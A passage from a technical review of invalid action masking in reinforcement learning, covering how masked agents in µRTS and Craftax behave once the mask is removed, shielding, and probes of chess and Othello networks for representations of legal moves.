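The clearer effect of training without a mask is slower learning. In the corridor task, the unmasked hybrid agents needed 84% of their training to reach a return of 1.0, while the masked ones needed 63%, a difference of about 42 million frames. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only four seeds and the spread was 11 to 12 percentage points. The difference is clearer for the recurrent network, which needed 29% of its training without the mask and 16% with it, with a spread of 2 points. Zabounidis and colleagues write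 that the delay takes up most of the training budget when rewards are sparse. That fits the hybrid agents in the corridor, but the delay of 100 million frames in Craftax was a tenth of the total.

In µRTS, by contrast, the unmasked agents never learned the task on the larger maps. But Huang and Ontañón trained them for only 500,000 steps, a two-thousandth of the training in Craftax, where the recovery alone took more than 100 million steps. Valid actions were also much harder to find in µRTS. On the 24 × 24 map, only one square in 288 holds a unit that the agent can command, whereas about one action in seven is valid in Craftax.

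Suppression may also have contributed to the failure in µRTS. When the worker moves to a new square, the agent can command it again only by selecting that square, which has been an invalid choice in every state so far. Each such move therefore meets the theorem's first condition. The base doesn't move, so its square is always valid. An agent that had learned to select only the base would make almost no invalid choices and harvest almost nothing, which matches the results in the table. Huang and Ontañón didn't record the probabilities that would confirm this, and nobody has published a run long enough to show whether their penalised agents would eventually have learned to harvest.

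## What masked agents do when the mask is removed

An agent trained with a mask learns its task without experiencing the consequences of invalid actions. If the mask is then removed, the agent has to choose from the full list of actions, including invalid ones whose scores training never directly corrected. The two main tests of this in games had very different results. Huang and Ontañón's agents kept harvesting, but at a reduced rate. Zabounidis and colleagues report that their agents' performance collapsed, although it isn't clear that those agents ran without a mask.

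### Harvesting without the mask

Huang and Ontañón trained agents in µRTS with their usual mask, then removed it so the agents could choose any square on the map. The table shows average results per episode. The last two columns are calculations that assume episodes of 200 steps and two valid squares, one for the base and one for the worker.

| Map | Return with the mask | Return without it | Steps choosing a square with no unit | Steps choosing somebody else's unit | Valid choices | Valid choices if picking at random |
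|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 63.6 | 17.6 | 59% | 12.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 25.9 | 128.8 | 7.8 | 32% | 2% |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 17.3 | 165.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 0.8% |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 17.4 | 150.1 | 0.9 | 25% | 0.35% |

The assumption about episode length is fairly safe, because an episode ends early only if the agent harvests every resource on the map, including those near the opponent's worker.

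On the largest map, the agents wasted three steps in four but still chose a valid unit about 70 times as often as random choice would. The share of valid choices is lower on the larger maps mainly because they have more invalid squares. The agents chose a valid square about 10 times as often as the average invalid one on the 4 × 4 map, and this ratio rose to 23, 26 and 93 on the larger maps.

The network could have this preference without working out from the board where its units are. The base never moves, and a harvesting worker moves back and forth over a few squares. If a network ignored the board and always divided its probability equally among the base's square and two squares the worker used, it would pick a valid unit two thirds of the time, more often than any of these agents did. Masked training could produce this habit by raising the logits of squares that were valid and useful.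 Placing the base and worker somewhere new would show whether the preference followed the units, but Huang and Ontañón don't report such a test.

The returns understate the loss. On the 4 × 4 map, 41% of the choices were invalid, but the return fell by only 16%. On the 16 × 16 map, the agents earned 17.3 points from about 34 valid choices, or roughly one point for every two valid choices. At that rate, an agent needs about 80 valid choices to earn 40 points, so it could waste more than half of its 200 steps and still match the masked agents. The drop would have been larger in a task with a tighter time limit.

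Performance without the mask was also unsteady. Huang and Ontañón recorded when the average return over ten episodes first exceeded 40. With the mask, this happened after 8.7% of training on the 4 × 4 map and 11.1% on the 10 × 10 map. Without it, the figures were 76.4% and 94.2%, and no agent reached that level on the two larger maps. At least one agent on each of the smaller maps therefore exceeded 40 without the mask at some point, but the final averages there were only 33.5 and 25.9. Either some agents never reached 40, or some reached it and then got worse. Both are plausible because masked training does not constrain the logits of invalid actions.

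### The comparison with penalised agents

Huang and Ontañón write that agents trained with a mask did significantly better than agents trained with an invalid action penalty, even after the mask was removed. That is true on the three larger maps, where no penalty produced an average return above 1. On the 4 × 4 map, the best penalised agents scored 40.0, and the agents whose mask had been removed scored 33.5. The next two penalties gave about 30, but a gap of 3 points isn't strong evidence with only four seeds, because one failed run can lower an average by 10 points.

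The comparison also mixes two skills, harvesting and avoiding invalid units. On the larger maps, the penalised agents hardly learned to harvest, so the masked agents had a large advantage before losing the mask. The penalised agents were usually far better at avoiding invalid units, though on the larger maps perhaps only because they did very little.

The agents trained with a penalty of zero had no mask and no explicit punishment for invalid actions. On the 4 × 4 map, where they learned to harvest, they made about 5 invalid choices per episode, compared with 81 for the masked agents without their mask. They had learned to choose valid units much more reliably from wasted steps alone. On the larger maps, they made 193, 187 and 199 invalid choices, and the masked agents made 137, 166 and 151. So an agent learns to avoid invalid actions by trying them if it also finds enough rewards to learn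 the task. If it doesn't, the masked agent makes fewer mistakes, because the masked agent has at least learned which units are useful.

### The collapse in Craftax

The results from Zabounidis and colleagues look much worse. Each cell in the table gives the return with the game's correct mask, then the return in their test without it. Each result averages four seeds, with 10,240 episodes per seed.

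| Network | Craftax | Craftax-Classic | MiniHack Corridor-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 30.4 → −0.9 | 19.3 → −0.8 | 0.9 → 0.1 |
| Recurrent | 38.3 → −0.9 | 20.4 → −0.9 | 1.0 → 0.2 |
| Hybrid | 45.6 → −0.9 | 18.9 → −0.9 | 1.0 → 0.3 |

In Craftax, each lost point of health subtracts 0.1 from the return, and each achievement adds at least 1. The player starts with nine points of health, so an agent that dies without achieving anything gets a return of −0.9. If the agents died in every episode, an average that rounds to −0.9 means they made at most about one achievement in 20 episodes. Random play would probably do better, since five to eight of the 43 actions are valid in a typical state and the easiest achievements, such as collecting wood, take only a few correct actions.

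Ignorance of the rules therefore can't be the whole explanation. An agent that gave every action the same score would play at random. To do worse than that, it must strongly favour useless actions, or something must stop it from taking useful ones. The cause depends on how the researchers ran the test.

### What the test measured

The figures come from columns headed as evaluations with predicted masks. Some agents had a feasibility classifier, an extra output trained to predict which actions are valid. For those agents, the program replaced the game's mask with the classifier's predictions and allowed any action whose predicted probability of being valid was above 0.5. But the agents in the table above trained with a mask and no classifier, so it isn't clear where their predicted masks would have come from.

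Zabounidis and colleagues give two explanations of the collapse. In the main text, they describe the masks as removed and attribute the collapse to the network's internal features, which had never had to separate states where an action was valid from states where it wasn't. In the appendix, they attribute it to the lack of a classifier. If the agents ran with no mask, their scores measure the unmasked policy. If an untrained classifier supplied the mask, it could have blocked valid actions arbitrarily, and the scores would be weak evidence of what the policy had learned.

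Some evidence favours the reading that there was no mask. The agents trained without a mask also had no classifier, and their scores are identical in both columns. The researchers evidently didn't apply an arbitrary mask to those agents, so they may not have applied one to the masked agents either.

The appendix also reports that, during the first 200 million frames of training with the hybrid network, the masked agents' networks gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where it was invalid. A masked policy would give it zero, so these probabilities must be from the unmasked policy. Without a mask, an agent with these probabilities would waste between a third and a half of its steps on "descend". That alone wouldn't reduce its score to −0.9, but the other invalid actions could also have had high probabilities.

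An untrained classifier also doesn't easily explain why the failure was so uniform. Its outputs would typically fall above or below 0.5 more or less by chance, so it would block different actions in different runs. Some of the 12 Craftax runs, four for each network, should then have kept the actions needed for at least a few achievements, but the reported spread between seeds is 0.0 for all three networks. If the classifier instead rejected every action and the program fell back on doing nothing, the player would stand still until it died and score −0.9 every time.

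The corridor results are harder to reconcile with an unmasked agent. By default, an invalid action there carries a penalty of 0.01 if it doesn't use up a turn, and an episode can last 1,000 steps. An agent that kept repeating such an action could lose up to 10 points, yet the average returns were between 0.1 and 0.3. So either the test left out the penalty or the agents rarely attempted those actions. In the second case, inability to tell valid actions from invalid ones is a poor explanation of the failure.

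It seems somewhat more likely that the agents ran without a mask, but the published figures don't settle it. According to the abstract published for the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference, training with a classifier allows an agent to work without the game's mask. The abstract doesn't cover how agents without a classifier behave once the mask is gone. A simple, direct test would be to supply a mask that allows every action, let the agent sample from its policy, and count the invalid attempts.

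### Why the two results could differ

If the Craftax agents did run without a mask, the size of the action list can't explain why they did so much worse than the µRTS harvesting agents, because the harvesting agents could face a longer one. Craftax has 43 actions, of which 12–19% are valid in a typical state, and the corridor task has 11, of which 27–45% are valid. On the largest µRTS map, only two of the 576 squares are valid. More options did hurt the agents within µRTS, but they still coped with a far smaller share of valid choices than the Craftax agents had.

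A better explanation is how often an action that is invalid in one state is useful in others. Most squares on a large µRTS map never hold a unit that the agent can command, so masked training never directly raises their logits. In Craftax, every action is valid in some state, and many are useful there. As in the earlier three-action example, raising the logit of "descend" on ladders can also raise it in states without a ladder, and because of the mask, no gradient from those states lowers it again.

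Longer training may have made this worse. The Craftax agents trained for a billion steps, 2,000 times as long as the harvesting agents. In the three-action example, the unmasked policy in state A got worse with more training, even as the masked policy improved. Nobody has tested Craftax agents without their mask at several points in training, which would show whether they get worse too.

The masks also differed in how much of the action they covered. In Craftax, the mask covered the whole action. In µRTS, it covered only which unit to command and which unit to attack. Harvesting doesn't involve an attack, so removing the mask affected only the choice of which unit to command. The agents had learned the other parts of a harvesting command, such as its type and direction, by trial and error while the mask was in place, and they kept those skills in the test.

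Invalid actions also do less harm in µRTS than in Craftax. The opponent's units in the µRTS harvesting task don't move, so a failed command wastes a step but leaves the situation unchanged. In Craftax, an invalid action has no effect of its own, but the player still gets hungrier and monsters approach, so an agent that wastes most of its steps may die before it can use the rest.

These agents are useful without a mask only because µRTS lets them try again after an illegal move. In a board game, an illegal move can mean losing. Under that rule, an agent with the best rate of valid choices in µRTS, 59%, would make an average of about 1.5 legal moves before its first illegal one. On the largest µRTS map, the rate was 25%, which would mean about one legal move every three games.

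How the agents selected actions probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. Zabounidis and colleagues sampled actions in their tests, and Huang and Ontañón describe sampling in training without mentioning a different method for the test. Always taking the top-scoring action instead could still change either result. If the agent on the 16 × 16 map always took its top-scoring square, it might pick a valid unit every time or repeat one invalid choice until the episode ended. The number of invalid choices doesn't show which would happen.

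### How far the unmasked policy can drift

*Strategies for Using Proximal Policy Optimization in Mobile Puzzle Games* (2020) describes an extreme case that occurred during training. Agents trained with PPO and a hard mask quickly earned high rewards, but training failed completely after about 1.5 million steps. The network had come to put 100% of its probability on an invalid action, so when the mask removed that action, no remaining action had any probability of being chosen.

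This looks like the rounding problem that can occur when a program applies the mask after the softmax. The developers weren't testing what would happen without the mask, but the probabilities show that the agent would have chosen the invalid action every time, even with sampling. The game's 0.5 penalty for invalid actions couldn't correct the network, because the mask kept the agent from ever receiving it.

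*Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the gradient to explain why a masked agent may do badly without its mask. It compares the standard masked gradient with naive masking, which also samples from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked one. In the notation used earlier, with $\hat{A}_t$ for the estimated advantage, the difference is

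$$g_{\text{mask}} - g_{\text{naive}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{\hat{A}_t}{v(s_t)} \sum_{a\ \text{invalid}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)\right].$$

When a valid action turns out better than expected, $\hat{A}_t$ is positive and this extra term favours higher probabilities for invalid actions. *Exploring the Use of Invalid Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this term causes the poor results without a mask. But the term only cancels the decrease in the invalid logits that naive masking would have caused in that state, so any rise in those logits must come from weights that the network shares with other actions or other states.

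The same paper concludes that the mask can't be removed from an agent trained in the standard way, because training optimises only the masked policy. Such training doesn't guarantee good unmasked play, but the conclusion is too strong as a prediction, since the harvesting agents earned 43–84% of their masked return without a mask.

### Removing masks that block unsafe or unwanted actions

The question of removal also applies to shields, which block actions that are allowed but dangerous. The shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates how likely each available action is to lead to a safety violation, such as a collision, within a set number of turns, and blocks actions that are much riskier than the safest one. It is meant to stay on during and after training, so the agent doesn't have to act without it.

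*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) studies agents that can't observe the full state of their environment. It warns that an agent becomes "overly reliant" on its shield if the shield suddenly disappears after training. It proposes applying the shield less and less often during training, so that the agent starts to experience the negative rewards for actions the shield would have blocked. This supports the idea that the problem lies in the missing experience, since the remedy supplies it.

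A mask can also hide a behaviour that the agent has learned to value. In *Strategy Masking* (2025), agents play a competitive game in which they can lie, and learn separate values for different kinds of reward, including one for lying. A mask sets how much each kind counts when the agent chooses an action. When the researchers restored the full weight of the lying reward in an agent trained with such a mask, the agent lied up to 70% of the time and won less often.

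The comparison with illegal moves is loose, because lying is a valid action in that game and the agent had an explicit value for it. An agent trained with an ordinary action mask has no experience of what its invalid actions would earn. When the mask is removed, it uses whatever scores those actions happened to acquire while it was learning about the valid ones, rather than a suppressed preference of this kind.

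## Whether a masked network represents which moves are illegal

A network that plays poorly without a mask may still encode which moves are legal, but no published probe seems to test this in an agent trained with a mask. The existing evidence is indirect: unmasked probabilities for a few actions, a measure of how similar a network's features are in different states, and probes of chess networks for related facts, such as which pieces can capture the queen.

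### What the raw outputs show

The clearest figures are for "descend" in Craftax. In states where the action was invalid, Zabounidis and colleagues' masked agents gave it an unmasked probability of about 0.3 to 0.5, compared with 0.023 under a uniform policy. For this action, the agents fail the test of giving invalid actions a low probability.

A masked agent doesn't need to learn where "descend" is valid. Its best rule may be roughly "descend whenever possible", and because the mask already removes "descend" where it is invalid, the network can follow the rule by giving "descend" a high logit in every state. Suppose a network gives "descend" a probability of 0.4 everywhere and divides the other 0.6 equally among the remaining 42 actions. On a ladder where five other actions are valid, the masked policy will choose "descend" with a probability of 0.85. The paper doesn't specify whether the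 reported probabilities of about 0.5 to 1 in valid states come from the masked policy. If they do, a network that couldn't tell a ladder from bare floor could produce both sets of figures.

A network that gives an illegal move a high probability can still distinguish the states where the move is illegal from those where it is legal. If its unmasked probability for "descend" were 0.4 in every state where descending is illegal and 0.8 in every state where it is legal, a cutoff at 0.6 would separate the two kinds of state perfectly. Without its mask, the agent would still attempt the illegal move on 40% of its steps in the first kind of state. It is therefore more useful to compare unmasked probabilities across both kinds of state than to look only at states where the move is illegal.

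In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) followed the network over a million training steps. Training begins with positions from completely random games, which the program uses up in fewer than 250 steps, and they write that from these games the network "starts assigning most weight to legal moves". Its preferences among the legal moves stay roughly uniform for about 25,000 steps, and it learns what the pieces are worth between about steps 10,000 and 30,000. The low scores of illegal moves early in training therefore can't come from a resemblance to losing moves, because the network has hardly learned which moves lose. These early outputs separate legality from quality better than a fully trained network's outputs could.

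The remark gives no figure for how much probability the network puts on legal moves before masking, and the paper's plots of move preferences can't supply one. McGrath and colleagues report that four common replies to White's pawn move to e4 held 20% of the probability in the untrained network, as expected for four of 20 legal replies. An untrained network would give those four about 0.09% over all 4,672 outputs, so the plots must show probabilities after masking. Still, "most weight" is a demanding standard, because in a position with 30 legal moves, a network that ruled out only the 2,814 outputs that are never legal and scored the others equally would put just 1.6% of its probability on the legal moves.

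The remark also suggests whether DeepMind trained the network with the masked loss or the full one, which the original AlphaZero paper left open. Under the masked loss, the logits of illegal moves get no gradient, so nothing would push the network's probability onto legal moves this early and this reliably. McGrath and colleagues also describe the policy output as a distribution over all moves. DeepMind therefore probably used the full loss, so this network's early learning of which moves are legal isn't evidence that networks trained with the masked loss do the same.

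### What feature correlations measure

Zabounidis and colleagues also compared the last hidden layer's activations in states where an action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. They used the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two lists of numbers rise and fall exactly in step. In the masked hybrid agents, the correlation stayed at about 0.8 to 1.0 throughout training, though an appendix gives 0.75 to 0.85 for "descend" over the first 200 million frames. In agents trained without a mask, the correlation for "descend" fell to about 0.3. They conclude that a masked network learns no features that distinguish valid states from invalid ones.

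That conclusion doesn't follow from the correlations. Suppose a layer has four units, with activations (10, 8, 9, 0) in a state where an action is invalid and (10, 8, 9, 1) in a state where it is valid. The correlation between the two sets of activations is above 0.999, yet the last unit separates the states perfectly. A policy could easily use that unit. With a weight of 10 on the last unit, −0.5 on the first and zero on the others, the action's logit would be −5 in the invalid state and 5 in the valid one.

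Zabounidis and colleagues also don't report how strongly the features of two invalid states typically correlate, which makes the correlations between valid and invalid states hard to interpret. Any two Craftax states have a lot in common, so their features probably correlate strongly whether or not "descend" is valid. A correlation of 0.8 between a valid and an invalid state is a large drop if two invalid states typically correlate at 0.99, but if they also correlate at 0.8, validity makes little difference to the features.

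The measure is better suited to its original purpose, checking whether updates spread from one state to another, which depends on the dot product of the two states' features. In the four-unit example, the two states are perfectly separable, yet an update that moves a logit by 1 in the first state also moves it by 1 in the second. High correlation therefore supports the account of valid action suppression but is weak evidence about what the network encodes. At most it suggests that any signal about legality is small compared with everything else in the layer, so the output would need large weights to use it.

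A low correlation doesn't prove that the network represents which moves are illegal. By the time the player has made the eight kills that open a ladder, their inventory and surroundings probably differ from those in a typical state, and the features may differ for that reason alone. Zabounidis and colleagues similarly attribute the drop to 0.3 in their unmasked agents to the policy's collapse rather than to learned validity.

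The timing in their appendix, for an agent trained without a mask but with a feasibility classifier, doesn't fit that explanation well. The probability of "descend" in valid states fell below 0.001 within 100 million frames. The correlation dropped from about 0.75 to 0.3 only later, at around 125 to 150 million frames, as the probability recovered. The classifier may have caused the drop in correlation, so this run doesn't show what happens without one. But training should push any unmasked agent to separate these states once it reaches ladders regularly, because it has to raise the logit of "descend" on an open ladder and lower it elsewhere, which it can't do if the features are the same in both places.

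### What a probe would have to show

A linear probe would test directly whether validity is readable. The researcher freezes the trained network, records its features $\phi(s)$ in many states, and fits a separate set of weights $u_a$ and a constant $b_a$ for each action:

$$P(a \text{ is valid in } s) = \sigma(\phi(s)^\top u_a + b_a),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The policy's own logit, $\phi(s)^\top w_a$, has nearly the same form. The probe therefore tests whether some set of weights could separate valid states from invalid ones, even though masked training gave the policy's weights no reason to.

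Zabounidis and colleagues train a feasibility classifier, a linear layer on top of the network's features, but its training also changes those features. Its accuracy therefore doesn't show what the network would have learned from masking alone. To find out, they could train the same kind of classifier on the frozen features of an agent trained with masking alone.

One would need to compare such a probe's accuracy with several baselines. The simplest is a classifier that always answers "invalid". In Craftax, 12–19% of actions are valid in a typical state, so this classifier is right 81–88% of the time. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, it is right for 99.4% of the outputs, or 98.4% if the never-legal outputs are left out. McGrath and colleagues avoided such a high baseline by balancing their data so that each yes-or-no concept was true in half the positions. They then rescaled the accuracy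 so that guessing scored 0 and a perfect probe scored 1.

The second comparison is with an untrained network of the same design. Random weights still pass on much of the input, so a probe can learn a surprising amount from them. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues trained a probe to predict where a piece would land two turns ahead. It was right 92% of the time on the trained network and 15% on a randomly initialised copy. Comparing the trained network only with a random guess among 64 squares, which would be right 1.6% of the time, could overstate the effect of training.

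McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's raw input. This comparison would be especially important in Craftax, where sleeping is valid only when the player's energy is 5 or lower, and drinking a potion requires having one. The network receives energy and potion counts as inputs, so a probe on the raw input could recover each rule with a single threshold. Making an iron pickaxe is a better test because it requires wood, stone, iron and coal, as well as a nearby crafting table and furnace.

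McGrath and colleagues point out that no layer can contain more information than the network's input. A layer can only make legality easier to read, so whether a network "contains" it is a question of degree and depends on how simple the probe has to be.

A probe may succeed by detecting something that only correlates with legality. If open ladders appear mainly late in an episode, a probe for "descend" could succeed by detecting how far the player has progressed. A stricter test would use pairs of states that differ in legality but in as little else as possible, such as the same player on the same ladder after seven kills and after eight. In chess, the pair could be two positions that are identical except for a pawn that blocks a rook's path in one of them.

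A probe's failure to find information is also hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues restricted their probes to a small share of the 16,384 activations in each layer, and warn that such probes can miss information spread across the board. The information may also be in a different layer. In AlphaZero, a probe for threats did best on an early layer and much worse on later ones, probably because the network had used the information and no longer kept it in a simple form. Zabounidis and colleagues measured their correlations in the last layer, and a test of that layer alone could miss such a signal.

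### Facts that good play requires

A mask removes the direct reason to learn which moves are legal, but an agent may still need many of the same facts to play well. The agents in Craftax, for example, also learn to predict their expected return. An open ladder should raise that return, because the next floor has new achievements, so a network that ignored ladders would make poor predictions. In the hybrid and recurrent agents, the policy and the return prediction share most of the network, so errors in the prediction can train shared features that detect an open ladder. The plain agent uses separate networks for the two. If masked agents learn about ladders through return prediction, a probe should detect open ladders more accurately in the hybrid and recurrent agents than in the plain agent's policy network.

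Another reason a masked network might represent which moves are illegal is that, in board games, the mask lists only the legal moves of the player whose turn it is. To judge whether a piece is safe, the network has to compute what the opponent could capture.

McGrath and colleagues found good evidence that AlphaZero's network represents possible moves. Probes trained on its activations could detect whether the opponent threatened checkmate, and their accuracy rose through the network. Accuracy for checks and queen captures rose over the early layers, which they interpret as the network working out possible moves step by step. They also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns. Some follow the diagonal moves of the player or the opponent. In the first layer, these patterns cover moves of at most three squares, and longer moves appear in later layers, because each convolution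 passes information only between neighbouring squares. A pattern in the third layer seems to represent how many of the opponent's pieces can move to each square. McGrath and colleagues caution that such interpretations need quantitative tests, ideally ones that change the input.

The opponent's moves are especially informative because even the full policy loss trains only the scores for moves by the player whose turn it is. AlphaZero therefore probably learned to track the opponent's moves because doing so helps it choose and evaluate its own, and the same would apply to a network trained with the masked loss. This fits the attack maps that trulses, the developer on TalkChess, reported in a network trained with the masked loss.

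However, representing which squares a piece attacks isn't the same as representing whether it can legally move. Suppose a white bishop stands on a file between its own king and a black rook. The bishop is pinned and has no legal moves, because any move would expose the king. But it still attacks squares along its diagonals, and the black king may not step onto them. Similarly, when a player is in check, most moves the pieces could otherwise make are illegal. In ordinary positions, a probe that had learned only how pieces move would be right almost every time, so it would take positions with pins and checks to show whether the network encodes legality itself.

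A masked network could even score captures without working out which of its own pieces can make them, unless it needed that information for something else. If the opponent leaves the queen undefended, the network can locate the queen and raise the score of every move that lands on the queen's square, from anywhere on the board. The mask removes the moves that no piece can make, and the search or the policy then chooses among the remaining captures. This is the chess equivalent of giving "descend" a high logit in every state.

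### Piece movement in Leela

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied is a transformer, a network whose attention heads pass information between parts of the input, in this case the squares of the board. The network computes a logit for every pair of squares, representing a move from one to the other, and the program masks the logits of illegal moves before the softmax.

Of the network's 360 heads, Jenner and colleagues identified 22 that closely follow the moves of knights, 27 that follow those of bishops and 29 that follow those of rooks. The designers supplied part of this knowledge by including in the input, for each square, a fixed list of the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. The network had to learn which of those moves belong to which piece, and when another piece blocks them.

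These heads affect Leela's choices. Jenner and colleagues used puzzles where the best line includes a second move by the same player. They blocked the heads for the piece type that makes the second move from passing on information from the square where that move lands. In 60% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Blocking the heads for other piece types in the same way had little effect. So Leela uses what it has learned about piece movement to evaluate the consequences of its moves.

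The network may not use that knowledge to rule moves out. The experiment measured the probability of a good legal move after masking. The mask gave illegal moves zero probability both before and after the change, so the experiment could not detect any effect on their raw logits. The 92% probe predicts strong moves, which are all legal, so it could succeed even if the network had no representation of illegal moves.

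In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) used the logit lens, a method that could fill this gap. It applies the network's output layers to activations from earlier in the network, to show which move the network would choose if it stopped there. They turned each layer into a player and held a tournament. The weakest player used the input encoding alone, before any information had passed between squares, and had a rating of 351, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

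That player couldn't have worked out whether a piece stood between a rook and its destination, because each logit depends only on the two squares involved, so the mask must have kept its moves legal. Researchers could find the layer, if any, at which the network begins to favour legal moves by applying the same method without the mask and adding up the probability of the legal moves at each layer. Sandmann and colleagues don't report this. They describe the network's output as a distribution over legal moves, as does *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), which examines the same network.

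It is also unclear whether Leela's training loss included illegal moves. Jenner and colleagues describe the mask in the network's output, but not whether the loss used it. Sandmann and colleagues describe the loss as a cross-entropy with the search's visit shares, which is consistent with including or excluding illegal moves. Alexander Lyashuk's statement that Leela trained illegal moves towards zero dates from 2018, when the project used an older kind of network. A legality signal in Leela would be unsurprising if the loss included illegal moves, but strong evidence that masked networks learn legality as a by-product of good play if it excluded them.

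### The contrast with Othello-GPT

To predict moves well, Othello-GPT had to learn which ones are legal. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) introduced this network, which receives the moves played so far in a game of Othello and predicts the next one. It has no mask and is not shown the board. The main version was trained on games of randomly chosen legal moves, so the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none.

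In Othello, a move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so a network must track the discs to predict legal moves well. Jenner and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that such networks do learn to track the board. Li and colleagues could read the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board, the network's predictions shifted to the moves that were legal on that board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) later showed that a linear probe is enough to read the board if it labels discs as "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white".

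Probing Othello-GPT for the board is a meaningful test because the network never receives the board as input. The same probe would prove nothing about AlphaZero or Leela because they do receive it. An equivalent test for them would check whether the network has computed the legal moves from the board.

The networks also differ in how their training treated illegal moves and in what researchers have tested.

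| Network | Illegal moves in the policy's training loss | Evidence on their raw scores | Test that altered activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked Craftax agents | Excluded | High for "descend" in invalid states | None reported |
| Trulses's masked chess network | Excluded | None reported | None reported |
| AlphaZero | Probably included | Most weight on legal moves, but no figure | None reported |
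| Leela | Not specified | None reported | Yes, but measured only on legal moves |
| Othello-GPT | Included, with no mask | Low for illegal moves | Yes, on the state of the board |

AlphaZero and Othello-GPT, the two networks with the clearest reason to represent legality, are also the ones whose outputs favour legal moves. That fits the idea that the training loss determines whether a network represents legality, but the comparison can't prove it because the networks differ in many other ways. The Craftax agents play a different type of game and learned from rewards, while AlphaZero learned to imitate a search and Othello-GPT learned to imitate recorded moves.

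### Encoding legality and using it

Even a successful probe wouldn't show that a masked network uses legality in its raw scores, because a network can represent information without using it to choose a move. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 chess puzzles in which the right move was Leela's first choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Probes could still read the winning continuation from the network's activations. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value prediction was higher after the right move than after the move it chose. The researchers traced many of the errors to a preference for safe moves in the late layers, and when they pushed the activations against that preference, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

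If Leela can compute a winning move and then not play it, a masked agent could encode which moves are illegal and still give them high scores. Training would also put less pressure on the masked agent to use this information, because Leela loses games when it passes over winning moves, whereas high scores on illegal moves don't affect the masked agent's results.

To test whether a network uses information about legality, researchers could adapt activation patching, which Jenner and colleagues used to locate the information that Leela's move choices depend on. They ran the network on a position and on a copy with a small change, such as an added pawn, then replaced the activations on one square in the first run with those from the second. Researchers could add a pawn that belongs to the player to move and blocks a rook's path, which makes the rook's moves to or past that square illegal. If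 patching in the activations from the pawn's square lowers the raw logits of those moves, the network uses the obstruction to score them.

The drop alone could reflect move quality, since a network may have learned that blocked rooks are less useful. As a control, researchers could place the pawn where it makes the same rook moves bad but leaves them legal, for example by having an enemy pawn guard the rook's destination. If the illegal moves lose much more of their raw score than the legal blunders, the network treats the two differently. If they lose about the same, or nothing at all, the network relies on the mask to distinguish them. The experiment would require the logits before masking and would be most informative on two copies of a network, one trained with each loss.

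## Training methods that teach validity while a mask is in use

An agent can learn which actions are valid without ever trying an invalid one, as long as its training loss depends on validity. Researchers have introduced this dependence through the policy gradient, a separate network output and, for a language model, the prompt. These methods leave the agent with different abilities after training, so success with one is weak evidence that the others work.

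### Naive masking

Naive masking requires no new loss. The program samples actions from the masked policy but computes the gradient from the unmasked one. By the valid-mass identity, each update then contains a term that a standard mask removes:

$$\hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) = \hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi^m_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \hat{A}_t \nabla_\theta \log v(s_t).$$

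The last term raises the valid mass when the estimated advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. In the four-action example with equal logits, an advantage of 1 lowers the invalid action's logit by 0.25, and an advantage of −1 raises it by 0.25. The agent never tries the invalid action, so the direction of the change depends only on the estimated advantage of the valid action it took.

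These changes cancel when the advantages are exact, because the gradient of $\log v(s)$ is the same for every valid action and the advantages in a state have a mean of zero under the masked probabilities. The naive gradient, averaged over the agent's choices, then equals the standard masked gradient, and the agent learns nothing about validity from it.

If the program uses the return instead of the advantage, the extra term averages $V(s)\nabla_\theta \log v(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the masked policy's expected return. This raises the valid mass $v(s)$ everywhere in a game with only positive rewards. If a loss scores −1, it raises the valid mass in winning positions and lowers it in losing ones. Subtracting $V(s)$ from the return normally leaves the expected update unchanged, but here it cancels the extra term on average, so the update no longer teaches the agent about validity.

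In practice the advantages are estimates, and their errors affect the valid mass. While an agent is improving, its value predictions tend to lag behind its returns, which makes the advantages positive on average and raises the valid mass. Huang and Ontañón weaken this effect by normalising the advantages, which includes subtracting their mean. The extra term then raises the valid mass where the agent did better than average and lowers it elsewhere. Random errors might also raise the valid mass, because each change to an invalid logit is proportional to the action's probability. An invalid action whose probability happens to fall therefore gets smaller changes afterwards and tends to stay unlikely.

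Huang and Ontañón tested naive masking on their µRTS harvesting task, with the mask on throughout. The table compares naive masking with standard masking. The last two columns give the share of training completed before the average return over ten episodes first exceeded 40.

| Map | Return, standard | Return, naive | Training needed, standard | Training needed, naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 8.7% | 11.7% |
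| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11.1% | 14.0% |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 11.5% | 30.6% |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 18.4% | 49.1% |

On the smallest map, naive masking did much better because the agent learned to cross the map and harvest the resources on the other side. On the larger maps, naive masking brought no improvement and the agent learned more slowly.

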